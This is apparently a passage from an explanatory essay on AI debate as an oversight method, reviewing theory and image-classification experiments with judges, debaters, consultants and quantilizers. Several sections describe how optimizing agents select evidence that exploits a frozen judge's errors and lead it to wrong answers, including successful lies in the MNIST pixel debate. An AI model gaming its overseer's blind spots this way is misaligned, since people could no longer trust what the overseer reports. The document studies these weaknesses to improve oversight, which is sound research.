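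One problem is poor estimates on rare masks. Jethani and colleagues hid each part of the input independently with probability one half. In a digit image of 784 pixels, such a mask nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 pixels visible. A judge trained this way was almost never trained on images with only six pixels visible, so its answers for them are mostly guesswork. In theory, it still learns the right probability for every mask. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult to achieve in practice, though their model performed about as well as separate models trained for each set of visible features.

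The other problem is that the judge's scores are noisy, and the debater picks the view that the judge scores highest. Even if the judge's errors average out to zero across masks, that view is likely to be one on which the judge errs in the debater's favour. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explains that a bidder is more likely to win after overestimating the value of the prize, so even bidders with unbiased estimates find that they have overestimated what they win.

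A rough calculation shows how much a debater can gain by searching for favorable evidence. In the image debates where agents reveal 4 of 36 cells, there are 58,905 possible masks. Suppose the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives) are off by a random amount with standard deviation 0.2, independently for each mask. The largest of that many normally distributed errors averages about 4.3 standard deviations, or 0.86, which is enough to move a judge from 0.50 to 0.70. Overlapping masks will share some errors, so the real gain should be smaller, but a debater can still find masks that mislead a judge with a very good average score.

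More training on random views fully fixes only the poor estimates on rare masks, and it does so fastest if the masks reveal as many parts as the debate will. It also reduces the noise in the judge's estimates, but a debater can still search for and exploit the noise that remains. Perfect estimates for every view would remove that problem too, but there are far too many possible views for any training run to come close. More random views don't help the judge account for the selection rule. In the three-cell consultancy, they bring the judge closer to the wrong answer, 0.60.

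### What debate can prove with a naive judge

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse debates before this kind of judge. In their model, a world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is the value of some function $f$ of those features. Each debater proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed $N$. They cannot lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge then computes the expected value of $f$ given the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

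The judge knows how common each world is and updates without arithmetic errors. According to a footnote, however, it treats the arguments as independently generated and ignores the possibility that debaters select them strategically. It would be an ideal judge if the arguments were randomly drawn, so the theorems describe what debate can achieve when the only source of error is ignoring how arguments are selected.

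If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, the judge is guaranteed to reach the correct answer, because either debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. This guarantee no longer holds when $f$ depends on $N+1$ features. For some questions the worst-case error is then 1, the largest possible, and for others the average error is 1/2.

The bad cases resemble familiar failures of argument. Suppose the question is whether the first $K$ cells are all black, and they are. The honest debater has to reveal all $K$, while the opponent uses its turns to reveal irrelevant cells. If the question is whether the number of black cells is odd, and every cell is a fair coin toss, the judge's probability stays at 1/2 until the last cell is revealed. If black cells are rare, the judge is confident throughout but reverses its answer each time one is revealed. A debater can also stall by revealing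 an unlikely problem, which forces the other to spend a turn revealing the equally unlikely fix.

A judge that took into account how debaters select evidence would avoid the first of these problems. If any of the $K$ cells were white, the opponent would have revealed it and won immediately. Because the opponent didn't, the judge can be certain that all of them are black, and the honest debater doesn't need to reveal anything. The odd-or-even question is harder to solve because a cell is evidence for or against either answer only once all the others have been revealed, so a debater's choice not to reveal a cell isn't suspicious.

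More favourable results hold when each feature is independent evidence about the answer, as in the black-and-white example. Log-odds then add up. Each debater plays its $N$ strongest pieces, and the judge's final log-odds are

$$p_0 + \mathrm{Ev}^{\uparrow}_N - \mathrm{Ev}^{\downarrow}_N,$$

where $p_0$ is the prior in log-odds and the other terms are the total strength of the best $N$ pieces on each side. Take an image of ten cells, seven black and three white. A judge that saw everything would put A at 0.835. With one, two or three cells each, the exhibits cancel and the judge stays at 0.50. With four each, B's advocate runs out of white cells and has to reveal a black one, which takes the judge to 0.692. With five each, everything is visible. Opposition starts to inform the judge only when one side runs out of good evidence.

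Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of speaking changes a debate's result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still be far from the truth. With independent evidence, order makes no difference, so the ten-cell debate with three exhibits each passes even though the judge ends at 0.50 instead of 0.835. Their bound on the remaining error is more useful here. If debaters lead with their strongest evidence, no hidden piece can be stronger than the last one shown, so the error in log-odds is at most that piece's strength times the number of hidden pieces. In the example, all four hidden cells are black, and the error equals the bound. To use the bound, the judge needs to know how many relevant pieces there are.

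They also prove a guarantee for questions on which each successive feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If debaters reveal features one binary digit at a time, the error is at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}$, where $L$ limits how steeply the answer can change. Both this proof and the one for questions with at most $N$ relevant features avoid the selection problem because the revealed facts alone confine the answer to a narrow range, regardless of who chose them. A naive judge is therefore safe when a debate ends with decisive evidence, but not when the judge must still weigh probabilities.

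### Silence as bad news

A judge can instead allow for selection. Milgrom studied this case using a buyer and a salesman. The salesman has $N$ pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He may withhold data or be vague, but he cannot say anything false. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every reasonable equilibrium, meaning one in which the buyer acts on whatever he is told and takes the salesman's motives into account.

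The salesman could always disclose everything, so he will withhold something only if the buyer's estimate of quality ends up at least as high as under full disclosure. But a buyer who reasons correctly cannot overestimate on average. If the estimate is never lower than under full disclosure and has the same average, it must be equal in every case, so withholding gains nothing. The buyer's extreme scepticism produces this result. He assumes that anything left out is as bad as it could be, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

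Debates limit the number of exhibits, a case Milgrom also covers. If the buyer can take in only $k$ of the $N$ pieces, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the $k$ best and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This requires that the pieces be independent given the product's quality, and that a higher reading on any piece always be better news. The three cells fit this description with $k=1$. A sceptical buyer who sees a black cell learns only that at least one of the three is black, which gives 0.544, while one who sees a white cell learns that all three are white, which gives 0.229. Scepticism corrects the bias but does not recover the information in the cells left out.

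The full-disclosure result depends on more than honest exhibits. The judge must know which side the advocate favors and be able to tell that something is missing. In the factory case, a juror who doesn't know how many inspection reports exist cannot count the missing ones against either side. Disclosure must also be free, and the advocate must be known to have the evidence. Kartik and colleagues show what happens when he may not have it. Suppose A's advocate sees a single cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise sees nothing, and that he shows black and hides white. If he were certain to have seen the cell, his silence would put A at 0.40. Because he may have nothing to show, silence puts A at 0.433, so an advocate with a white cell does better by staying silent than by showing it.

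Competition alone does not fix selective disclosure. In the model of Kartik and colleagues, where parties hold independent pieces of evidence and disclosure carries no penalty, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so a rival adds only its own evidence. When withholding carries a penalty, however, each additional party makes the others disclose more, whether their interests are opposed or aligned. This gives some reason to penalise omissions in a debate, if someone can detect them.

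Milgrom and Roberts found that when parties have opposed interests, competition between them can bring out all the relevant information even if the decision-maker is unsophisticated. In some settings, though, competition and scepticism are enough only together. A cap on exhibits often makes it impossible for debaters to show all the relevant information, so a judge in a capped debate has more use for scepticism than the result about opposed interests might suggest.

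A judge can also be too sceptical, as when it assumes the worst about an advocate who was merely ignorant, though people in experiments tend to be too trusting. How sceptical a judge should be depends on how the advocate selects evidence, which in turn depends on the judge. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the buyer's beliefs and the salesman's strategy already fit each other. A judge trained on random views, by contrast, starts out treating evidence as if it had been drawn at random.

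## What happens when debaters optimise against a frozen judge

Two experiments with small images measured how much damage debaters can do by exploiting a frozen judge. In both, the debaters could test a great many selections on the judge before revealing anything, so the results show what very capable debaters can achieve.

### The pixel debate of 2018

Irving and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. The network learned to name each digit from a few random non-black pixels. Its accuracy was 48.2% with 4 pixels and 59.4% with 6, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers then froze the network and used it as the judge.

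This judge was not quite a random-view judge, because a mask that covers only pen strokes depends on the image. But the debaters also had to choose from the pen strokes, so the judge had already learned to allow for this restriction. Its training had not included debaters choosing among those pixels in order to win.

In each debate, one agent had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Both saw the whole image and took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time until 4 or 6 were visible, so each supplied half of the evidence. The agent whose digit got the higher score from the judge won, whatever scores the other eight digits got.

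The agents were search programs, not trained networks. They chose each move with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from board games in which a program plays out many possible continuations, then makes the move it has tried most often. They played out 10,000 continuations per move and used the judge to score the view at the end of each.

The liar had to commit to its false digit before anyone revealed a pixel. It could choose any of the nine wrong digits, so Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Tree search is partly random, and taking the liar's best result from nine games favours lucky runs, so they averaged three runs of each game. Without that adjustment, the honest agent's results were a little over one point lower.

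The table gives the percentage of test images on which the honest agent won, next to the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest agent | | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Average | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest agent | | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | | 81.5 | 90.4 |
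| 6 | Average | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

### Ten labels or two

In the experiment's best-known result, debate raised accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with 4. The two figures in each pair measure different tasks. On random pixels, the judge is right only if it scores the correct digit above all nine others, whereas in a debate with commitment the correct digit only has to outscore the one the liar committed to. Suppose the image is an 8, the liar has committed to 5, and the judge scores 3 highest, then 8, then 5. The honest agent wins, although the judge on its own would have answered 3. Accuracy on random pixels would also be higher than 59.4% under this more lenient scoring, but the paper gives no figure for that.

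The debate without commitment is a closer comparison because the judge's task is the same as on random pixels, and only the way pixels are selected has changed. The judge names whichever of the ten digits it scores highest, and the liar wins if that answer is wrong. Accuracy rises from 59.4% to 74.4% with 6 pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with 4. About half of the well-known gain with 6 pixels, and more than two thirds of it with 4, therefore appears only when the liar has to commit.

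Even though a liar chose half the pixels to fool the judge, the judge still did better than on random pixels. The opposite happened with the black-and-white cells, where two random cells helped the judge more than a debate did. This is probably because some pixels of a digit reveal more than others, so an honest agent who can choose only two or three can pick the most informative ones.

The 88.9% figure, measured with commitment, estimates how often honesty is the winning strategy, because an agent free to choose its answer would do best to choose the truth whenever the truth beats every lie. The 74.4% figure is how often the judge ends up with the right answer. Commitment helps the honest agent because a liar who hasn't committed can change its answer as the game goes on. If the honest agent's first pixel rules out a 3, the liar can start choosing pixels that suggest an 8, so the honest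 agent has to guard against nine lies with very few pixels.

The debater who moves second has an advantage. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first player had a winning plan, the second could adopt the same plan and ignore the first player's previous move each time. With 4 pixels and no commitment, the honest agent won 68.4% of the time when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely better than random pixels. Commitment cut this gap from 17.4 points to 2.9. This fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion that a debate is probably far from the truth if its result depends a lot on who speaks first.

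### Why the successful lies were eights and nines

On random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. In debates with commitment, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think the rule about non-black pixels was probably responsible. An 8 has ink in most of the places where a 5 has ink, plus some strokes that close the gaps, so any inked pixel from a 5 could plausibly belong to an 8. A black pixel in one of the gaps would refute the lie that a 5 is an 8, but the rules did not allow anyone to reveal one. The reverse lie is harder to sustain, because an honest agent can show a pixel from a stroke that a 5 doesn't have.

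Some of the liar's success was therefore unrelated to the judge's training, since a better-trained judge would still not have seen the black pixel. Before blaming the judge when a debate goes wrong, it is worth checking whether the honest side was allowed to reveal the evidence it needed.

Irving and colleagues also released a website where people could play a version of the game in words. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about which it is, and may each reveal one pixel to a human judge over the whole debate. Lying was extremely difficult in informal play, though there were no formal results. One pixel is enough because a debater can assert that a certain spot is green without revealing it. If that is false, the opponent can win by revealing the spot, so leaving it covered amounts to agreeing. A person can infer this from the opponent's silence, but the frozen network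 could not.

### A larger experiment with a consultant

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether a consultant, free to pick its own answer, would have done just as well. The 2026 study of small-image debates in which agents uncover 4 of 36 cells made that comparison. Agents could reveal any cell, including blank ones, so an honest agent could show where ink was missing.

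The researchers used three collections with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also made a "whitened" version of each, transforming every class separately so that all classes have the same average image and the pixels within a class are uncorrelated. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values can then do no better than guess, so the judge has to rely on subtler patterns.

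For each of the six datasets, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on images randomly masked to show 4 cells, then froze it as the judge. They trained a second network on whole images to show how much accuracy was possible.

They also let an agent search, for each image, for the mask that made the judge most confident in the whole-image network's answer. On those masks the judge was nearly as accurate as the whole-image network, with both at 99.24% on MNIST and the judge at 70.15% against the network's 70.88% on CIFAR-10. The researchers take this as a sign of how much good evidence selection could achieve. It also suggests that an agent can lead the judge to a wrong answer with four well-chosen cells, and seems to do so about as easily as it leads the judge to a right one. The whole-image network misclassified about 29% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and if the judge had often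 differed from the network on those, the judge's accuracy would have been higher.

Write $J_c(m)$ for the probability that the judge gives to class $c$ when mask $m$ decides which cells are visible. A consultant that optimises fully looks at every class and every mask, and commits to the class that achieves

$$\max_c \; \max_m \; J_c(m).$$

In the debate, the first agent commits to a class and an opponent tries to lower the judge's probability for that class. The opponent has no answer of its own to defend. In the two-turn version, the first agent reveals a pair of cells $a$ and the opponent then reveals a pair $b$, so the first agent commits to the class that achieves

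$$\max_c \; \max_a \; \min_b \; J_c(a \cup b).$$

In the four-turn version, the agents alternate single cells. The researchers computed the judge's answer for all 58,905 masks of every test image and worked backwards through the complete game, so they did not need tree search or any other approximation. The two-turn version has 630 possible opening pairs, with 561 replies to each.

Selection accuracy is how often the first agent commits to the correct class, and judge accuracy is how often the judge's own top class is correct. The researchers treat selection accuracy as more important because a system trained by debate would later answer without a debate.

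### Quantilization

Another way to protect a frozen judge is to limit how hard the agents optimise. The researchers did this with quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution over actions, such as the things a person might do. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. At $q = 1$ it follows the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches a full optimiser.

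The attraction is a guarantee. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so for any cost that is never negative,

$$\text{expected cost of the quantilizer} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost of the base distribution}.$$

Suppose that 1% of masks would badly mislead the judge. A random draw would select one of them 1% of the time. A consultant that draws from the top tenth of masks would show one at most 10% of the time, even if all the misleading masks are in that tenth. If it draws from the top hundredth, it could show a misleading mask every time.

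In the image experiments, the base distribution was a uniformly random choice of cells, and the dial was a number $k$. For each class, the consultant finds the $k$ masks that score best and averages the judge's probability over them. It commits to the class with the highest average,

$$\arg\max_c \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{best } k \text{ for } c} J_c(m),$$

and then shows the judge one of those $k$ masks at random. At $k = 1$ this is the full optimiser. At $k = 58{,}905$ the consultant shows a completely random mask and commits to the class that the judge favours on average over all of them. In debates, each agent likewise ranks its possible moves and picks at random from its best $k$.

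The researchers describe the dial as a measure of capability, which is a little misleading. It is best understood as measuring how hard the agents optimise their choice of evidence. A consultant at the random end still knows the judge's answer on every mask and uses all those answers to choose its class. The debaters also know exactly how randomly everyone will play later in the game, which real agents with limited ability would not. The dial does not apply to the choice of class, because picking classes at random would produce random answers.

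### The harder a consultant searches, the worse its answers

As the consultant moved from random evidence towards full optimisation, its selection accuracy fell on all six datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.73% to 71.95% on whitened MNIST and from 72.50% to 50.62% on whitened FashionMNIST. The decline was almost steady, and accuracy was never more than 0.17 points higher than with random evidence.

The table gives selection accuracy in per cent, except in the columns for the judge on one random mask and the network that sees whole images, which give the networks' own accuracy. The debates are the four-turn version.

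| Images | Judge, one random mask | Average over all masks | Consultant, full optimisation | Debate, full optimisation | Network that sees the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.30 | 99.24 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.32 | 99.74 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.61 | 90.51 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.56 | 97.00 |
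| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.83 | 70.88 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.33 | 69.62 |

On whitened FashionMNIST, the fully optimised consultant was right less often than the judge was on a single random mask of four cells, even though the consultant could see the whole image and searched every possible selection.

This is an example of the winner's curse. A fully optimised consultant compares 58,905 masks for each of ten classes and answers with the class that has the highest of these nearly 590,000 probabilities. The true class may do well on thousands of masks, but it loses if the judge gives any of the nine false classes a slightly higher probability on just one mask than it gives the true class on its best mask. The consultant therefore answers wrongly when a blind spot in the judge gives a false class the highest score, even though it isn't trying to deceive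 anybody.

The damage depends a good deal on the images. The three largest falls all came from whitened datasets. On the ordinary versions, the consultant lost 3.1 points on MNIST, 6.8 on FashionMNIST and 8.2 on CIFAR-10. Whitening depends on each image's class, so preparing the images requires knowing the right answers, and the process may leave traces of the class in them. That would explain why the whole-image network did better on whitened FashionMNIST (97.00%) than on the originals (90.51%). The losses on the ordinary versions are probably a better guide to natural images, though a judge of harder questions may well have more blind spots than a judge of digits.

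Debate held up much better, with selection accuracy 4.8 to 22.9 points above the consultant's when both agents optimised fully. To win with a freak mask, the first agent would need all four of its cells, and the opponent controls two of them. The opponent will never complete the mask, so a class whose whole case depends on one unusual combination has a low value in the debate. The first agent does better to commit to a class that stays plausible under every reply, which is usually the true one.

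### Averaging the judge over random masks

The comparison with the consultant makes debate look very effective. A simpler comparison is less flattering. The column for the average over all masks shows what happens when nobody selects evidence at all and the answer is just the class with the highest average probability,

$$\frac{1}{58{,}905} \sum_m J_c(m).$$

At full optimisation, debate scored between 4.0 points below this average and 1.8 points above it. The researchers also looked for the level of randomness, equal for both agents, at which debate did best. At that level, debate beat the average on every dataset, by 2.87 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.90 on MNIST, and less than one point on the other four. Picking the best level after seeing the results slightly overstates debate's performance. Each dataset also had only one frozen judge, so nobody knows whether the smaller leads would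 remain if another judge were trained.

Averaging works so well because it uses the entire image. Each view contains at most four cells, but every cell appears in one ninth of the masks, and any one mask that misleads the judge has only 1/58,905 of the weight. On MNIST, averaging raised accuracy from 60.59% for the judge alone to 93.53%.

Averaging over a few hundred randomly chosen masks gives nearly the same result as averaging over all 58,905. In a separate run with a slightly different judge, one mask gave 51.35% on whitened FashionMNIST, 256 masks gave 64.36%, and all of them gave 64.57%. On CIFAR-10, one mask gave 37.41%, 144 gave 45.75%, and all of them gave 46.12%. A few hundred calls to the judge take little compute if the judge is a small network, but would be infeasible for a human.

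Averaging can reach only a limited accuracy, and the limit is lowest where the class depends on how a large number of parts of the image fit together. A judge that sees four cells at a time can't recognise a pattern spread over ten, even with averaging. On whitened FashionMNIST, the average was right on 72.50% of images and the whole-image network on 97.00%. Debate with a frozen judge did not close that gap on any of the datasets, although the search for the best masks had shown that four cells could in principle nearly close it.

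### When the answer is right and the judge is wrong

Selection accuracy and judge accuracy can differ widely, and they often move in opposite directions. On whitened MNIST, a consultant at the fully random setting combined thousands of views to choose a class, and it chose correctly 94.73% of the time. The judge, which saw only one random mask from the consultant, was right 57.99% of the time.

As the consultant optimised harder, it showed clearer evidence and judge accuracy rose to a peak of 79.46%. After that, the consultant was mostly finding masks that exploited the judge's errors, and accuracy fell to 71.95%. The same rise and fall occurred on five of the six datasets, with accuracy peaking between 78% and 95% of the way to full optimisation. On ordinary MNIST, accuracy kept rising to the end.

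At full optimisation, judge accuracy equals the accuracy of the consultant's own answers. The consultant commits to the class that gets the highest probability on any mask and then shows that mask, so the judge's top class is always the consultant's answer. On whitened MNIST, optimisation raised judge accuracy from 57.99% to 71.95% but made the consultant's own answers much less accurate, so judge accuracy alone would give a misleading picture of the effect of optimisation.

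In a debate, the first agent's accuracy and the judge's accuracy differ even at full optimisation. On whitened MNIST, the first agent was right 93.32% of the time and the judge 75.76%. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first agent can guarantee the true class A a probability of 0.35 against the best possible attack, and the false class B only 0.30, so it commits to A. The opponent then picks cells that make A look doubtful. On the final view, the judge gives B 0.40 and A 0.35, so it chooses B even though the agent's answer was correct.

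When the two agents' strengths were varied separately, a stronger opponent made the first agent's answers slightly more accurate on all six datasets in two-turn debates and on five of them in four-turn debates. A stronger opponent also lowered judge accuracy, while a stronger first agent raised it. The opponent keeps the first agent honest by threatening to confuse the judge, and this threat works because the opponent does confuse the judge.

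The better measure depends on how people would use the system. If debate is a training method and users later receive only the trained system's answers, selection accuracy is what affects them. If someone plans to read each debate and act on the verdict, judge accuracy matters more, and debate's record on that measure is weaker. Debate beat the fully optimised consultant on five of the six datasets, but with each method at its best setting, the consultant was ahead on four and debate's largest lead was 1.16 points.

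This comparison is arguably unfair to debate, because only two of its four cells come from an agent that is trying to make a case. The researchers acknowledge the handicap but keep the budgets equal, since an oversight method that needs more evidence to reach the same accuracy is not an improvement. They suggest trying three cells for the first agent and one for the opponent.

The same distinction helps interpret the 2018 results. Debate without commitment measured judge accuracy, so its proper baseline is the judge's accuracy on random pixels, which Irving and colleagues reported. Debate with commitment is closer to selection accuracy, so its natural baseline would be an average over many random masks, which they did not compute. The 2026 figure of 93.53% on MNIST doesn't transfer directly, since a cell shows more than a pixel does, but that figure makes it quite possible that averaging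 would have matched the 88.9%.

### What the opponent contributes

The researchers conclude that, against a frozen judge, the opponent acts mainly as a regulariser, a constraint that stops an optimiser from exploiting quirks in what it is optimising against. On this view, debate helps because the opponent keeps the first agent away from rare misleading masks. It does not help in the way the complexity theory predicts, by bringing out evidence that lets a weak judge settle questions it otherwise could not.

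The similar accuracy of debate and averaging is good evidence for this, because both methods remove the influence of rare masks. The results with more turns also support it. In the theory, each further turn lets the judge settle harder questions, but selection accuracy in the two-turn and four-turn debates differed by less than half a point on every dataset. Judge accuracy did rise by 0.4 to 2.9 points with four turns, perhaps because the first agent could use its second cell to answer the opponent's first.

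The evidence falls short of proof, since two methods can have the same accuracy and be right about different images, and the published comparison is of totals. On whitened FashionMNIST, debate's best result was almost three points above the average, which is hard to put down to the removal of bad masks alone. The design also gave the opponent little chance to do anything else. It had no answer of its own to argue for, and the judge could not tell which agent had revealed which cell. The theory assumes a judge that takes the contest into account, so an experiment with a judge that ignores it cannot refute the theory. (Debate did not clearly beat consultancy when the same researchers retrained their judges, either.)

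Even if the opponent is only a regulariser, it has a practical advantage over alternatives such as quantilization, which protects the judge only if developers can control how hard an agent optimises. Nobody can reliably do this in a large trained model. Debate gave good results without limiting either agent's optimisation. The protection was incomplete, since debate still lost 4 points compared with averaging on whitened CIFAR-10, but the lone consultant lost nearly 13.

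The biggest doubt about these results is whether they extend beyond images. The researchers point out that random evidence is unusually informative here, in that the class the judge favours on average over random cells is usually the right one. Most questions people would want to settle by debate are different. Random lines from a book will seldom answer a question about its plot, and averaging the answers of readers who each saw a few random lines might favour the wrong one. Quantilization would also work less well, because it needs a base distribution that is already safe and useful.

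In the factory trial, suppose that one of the 200 inspection reports proves that the owner forged the safety certificates, and the other 199 are clean. Six reports drawn at random would include the decisive one 3% of the time. Averaged over many draws, jurors would be confident that the factory was well run. The factory's lawyer, acting alone as a consultant, would never show them the report. An opposing lawyer would show it, and even a juror who believed that all the exhibits were drawn at random would understand what it meant. Debate would then be far better than averaging, for a reason that has little to do with regularisation. The image experiments contain few cases like this, so they probably understate what an opponent can add when one piece of evidence is decisive.

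## Retraining the judge on the evidence debaters choose

When a judge trains on the evidence that debaters choose, every mistake the debaters exploit becomes a training example. The other half of the 2026 study of small-image debates trained judges this way, again letting them see 4 of an image's 36 cells.

The researchers also wanted a fairer test of the complexity argument, because debate may help a random-view judge only by making up for weaknesses that the theory assumes do not exist.

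### The training loop

The loop runs for ten passes through the training images, in batches of 128. Each step goes like this:

1. The current judge defines the game, because its scores decide which plays win. A play consists of the four revealed cells and, in some versions, the classes to which the agents have committed.
2. The agents search for their best play against those scores. They are search procedures with nothing to learn, so they respond afresh to each new judge.
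3. The judge reads the resulting play and gives a probability to each of the ten classes.
4. The judge takes one gradient step, a small change to its parameters that raises the probability of the true class.

The loop then repeats with the updated judge. Write $\theta$ for the judge's parameters, $\pi_\theta(x)$ for the play that the agents choose on image $x$ against that judge, and $J^\theta_y$ for the probability that the judge gives to the true class $y$. The loop tries to minimise

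$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log J^\theta_y\big(\pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The judge's parameters affect both how it evaluates evidence and which evidence the debaters choose. Each gradient step improves the evaluation but treats the debaters' choice as fixed.

### Does the loop settle?

The researchers expect the retraining to settle. The agents choose from a finite list of plays, so a small enough change in the judge doesn't change their choice unless two plays are exactly tied. The slope the judge follows is therefore the true slope of the loss $L$ almost everywhere. The judge is also the only learner, so there is no second learner whose updates could make the two cycle. A judge that minimises $L$ and isn't at a tie has nothing left to correct. The researchers saw no instability in practice.

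This argument is weaker than it looks because $L$ can jump at a tie. Suppose the image is a 3, and the judge's two highest scores are 0.60 for "3" on one mask and 0.60 for "8" on another. If a consultant shows the first mask, the loss is $-\log 0.60 = 0.51$. If it shows the second, the judge gives "3" at most 0.40, and the loss is at least 0.92. A tiny change in the judge can change which mask the consultant shows, and the slope doesn't reflect the resulting jump in loss. The function $2\lfloor\theta\rfloor - \theta$ is an extreme case. It slopes downwards everywhere except at whole numbers, where it jumps up by 2, so gradient descent keeps increasing $\theta$ forever and the function's value rises overall. Nothing suggests that the image judges behaved like this, but the argument about slopes can't rule it out.

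Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the data they learn from. They call a model stable if no other model does better on the data it produces, and optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it produces. In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin toss and its prediction shifts the coin's bias. The probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $X$ is 1 or −1 and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. Retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the loss is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33, so retraining an optimal model moves it away from the optimum.

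A judge can improve by reading the evidence better or by scoring debates in a way that leads debaters to choose more informative evidence. The retraining loop directly rewards only better reading. It could therefore settle on a judge that makes the best use of the evidence it sees, even though debaters would have shown a different judge more informative evidence.

The known convergence guarantees don't cover this loop. Perdomo and his co-authors require a strongly convex loss, which a neural network does not have, and data that shift only a little when the model changes a little. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, drop the requirement of convexity in the parameters. They still need the data to change smoothly with the model's predictions, whereas an agent that always takes the best play can switch masks after an arbitrarily small change.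 Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the model to influence its data strongly, provided that part of the target doesn't depend on the model and that training penalises large predictions. The first condition holds here because an image's true class doesn't depend on the judge. However, Hardt's proof also needs each new prediction to be a linear function of the last one plus a constant, and a search for the best play doesn't produce that relationship.

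The case for stability is therefore mostly empirical. The agents' search method probably contributed to it. Checking every play at every step would have been too slow, so the agents considered a random sample of 1,296. In consultancy, any particular mask had only about a 2% chance of being in the sample, so changing which mask ranked highest had little effect on the evidence as a whole.

There is separate evidence that this kind of training can make a judge robust. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier, which acts as the judge, alongside a single prover that always argues for "yes". In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a small plus sign in a 10-by-10-pixel image was a particular colour. The verifier could process only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training,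 the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover against it. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim, whereas one trained with an always-helpful prover accepted them all.

Anil and his co-authors also prove that the order of moves matters. If the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds, every equilibrium is a reliable method of checking. If the prover goes first, its best strategy is to reveal nothing useful. The image loop has the right order, since the agents respond to the judge, but the judge's updates don't anticipate that response. The loop might therefore reach a worse equilibrium, such as one in which the judge ignores what the agents tell it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) points out that there is no formal guarantee of finding a reliable equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks.

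### Three scoring rules

In every debate, the first agent commits to a class $a$ before anyone reveals a cell. The researchers tried three rules for what the opponent does. In the table, $J_c$ is the judge's probability for class $c$ once all four cells are visible. The first agent tries to raise the payoff, and the opponent tries to lower it.

| Rule | When the opponent names a class $b$ | Payoff |
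|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric | Never | $J_a$ |
| Symmetric | Straight after the first agent | $J_a - J_b$ |
| Late commitment | After all the cells are visible | $J_a - \max_b J_b$ |

The asymmetric rule lets the opponent cast doubt on the first agent's class without defending an alternative, so the judge may end up less confident than it should be.

The symmetric rule makes the opponent defend an answer, but the opponent can choose the same answer as the first agent. If the image is so clearly a 7 that any other class would lose, the opponent does best to say "7" as well. The payoff is then $J_7 - J_7 = 0$ whatever the cells contain, so neither agent has a reason to prefer one cell to another, and the judge gets effectively random evidence.

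Requiring the agents to give different answers, as the 2018 pixel debate did, would close the loophole. The researchers advise against this for realistic debates because nobody can reliably tell whether two free-form answers differ in substance. They instead propose late commitment, where the payoff is zero if the first agent's class ranks first on the final view and negative otherwise. The first agent therefore needs cells that make its class rank first, and the opponent needs cells that put another class ahead.

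### A judge that sees only the cells

The simplest judge design is a ten-way classifier that sees the revealed cells but not the agents' claims. In the debate versions, it also sees which agent revealed each cell. As a control, the researchers also trained judges on the four selected cells in random order, so that they could not tell who had revealed each one. The table gives MNIST results in per cent. The researchers reported only judge accuracy for this version of consultancy.

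| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy, shuffled | Selection accuracy | Selection accuracy, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.79 | | | |
| Asymmetric, two turns | 92.30 | 86.98 | 92.60 | 91.43 |
| Asymmetric, four turns | 85.19 | 73.67 | 86.81 | 87.11 |
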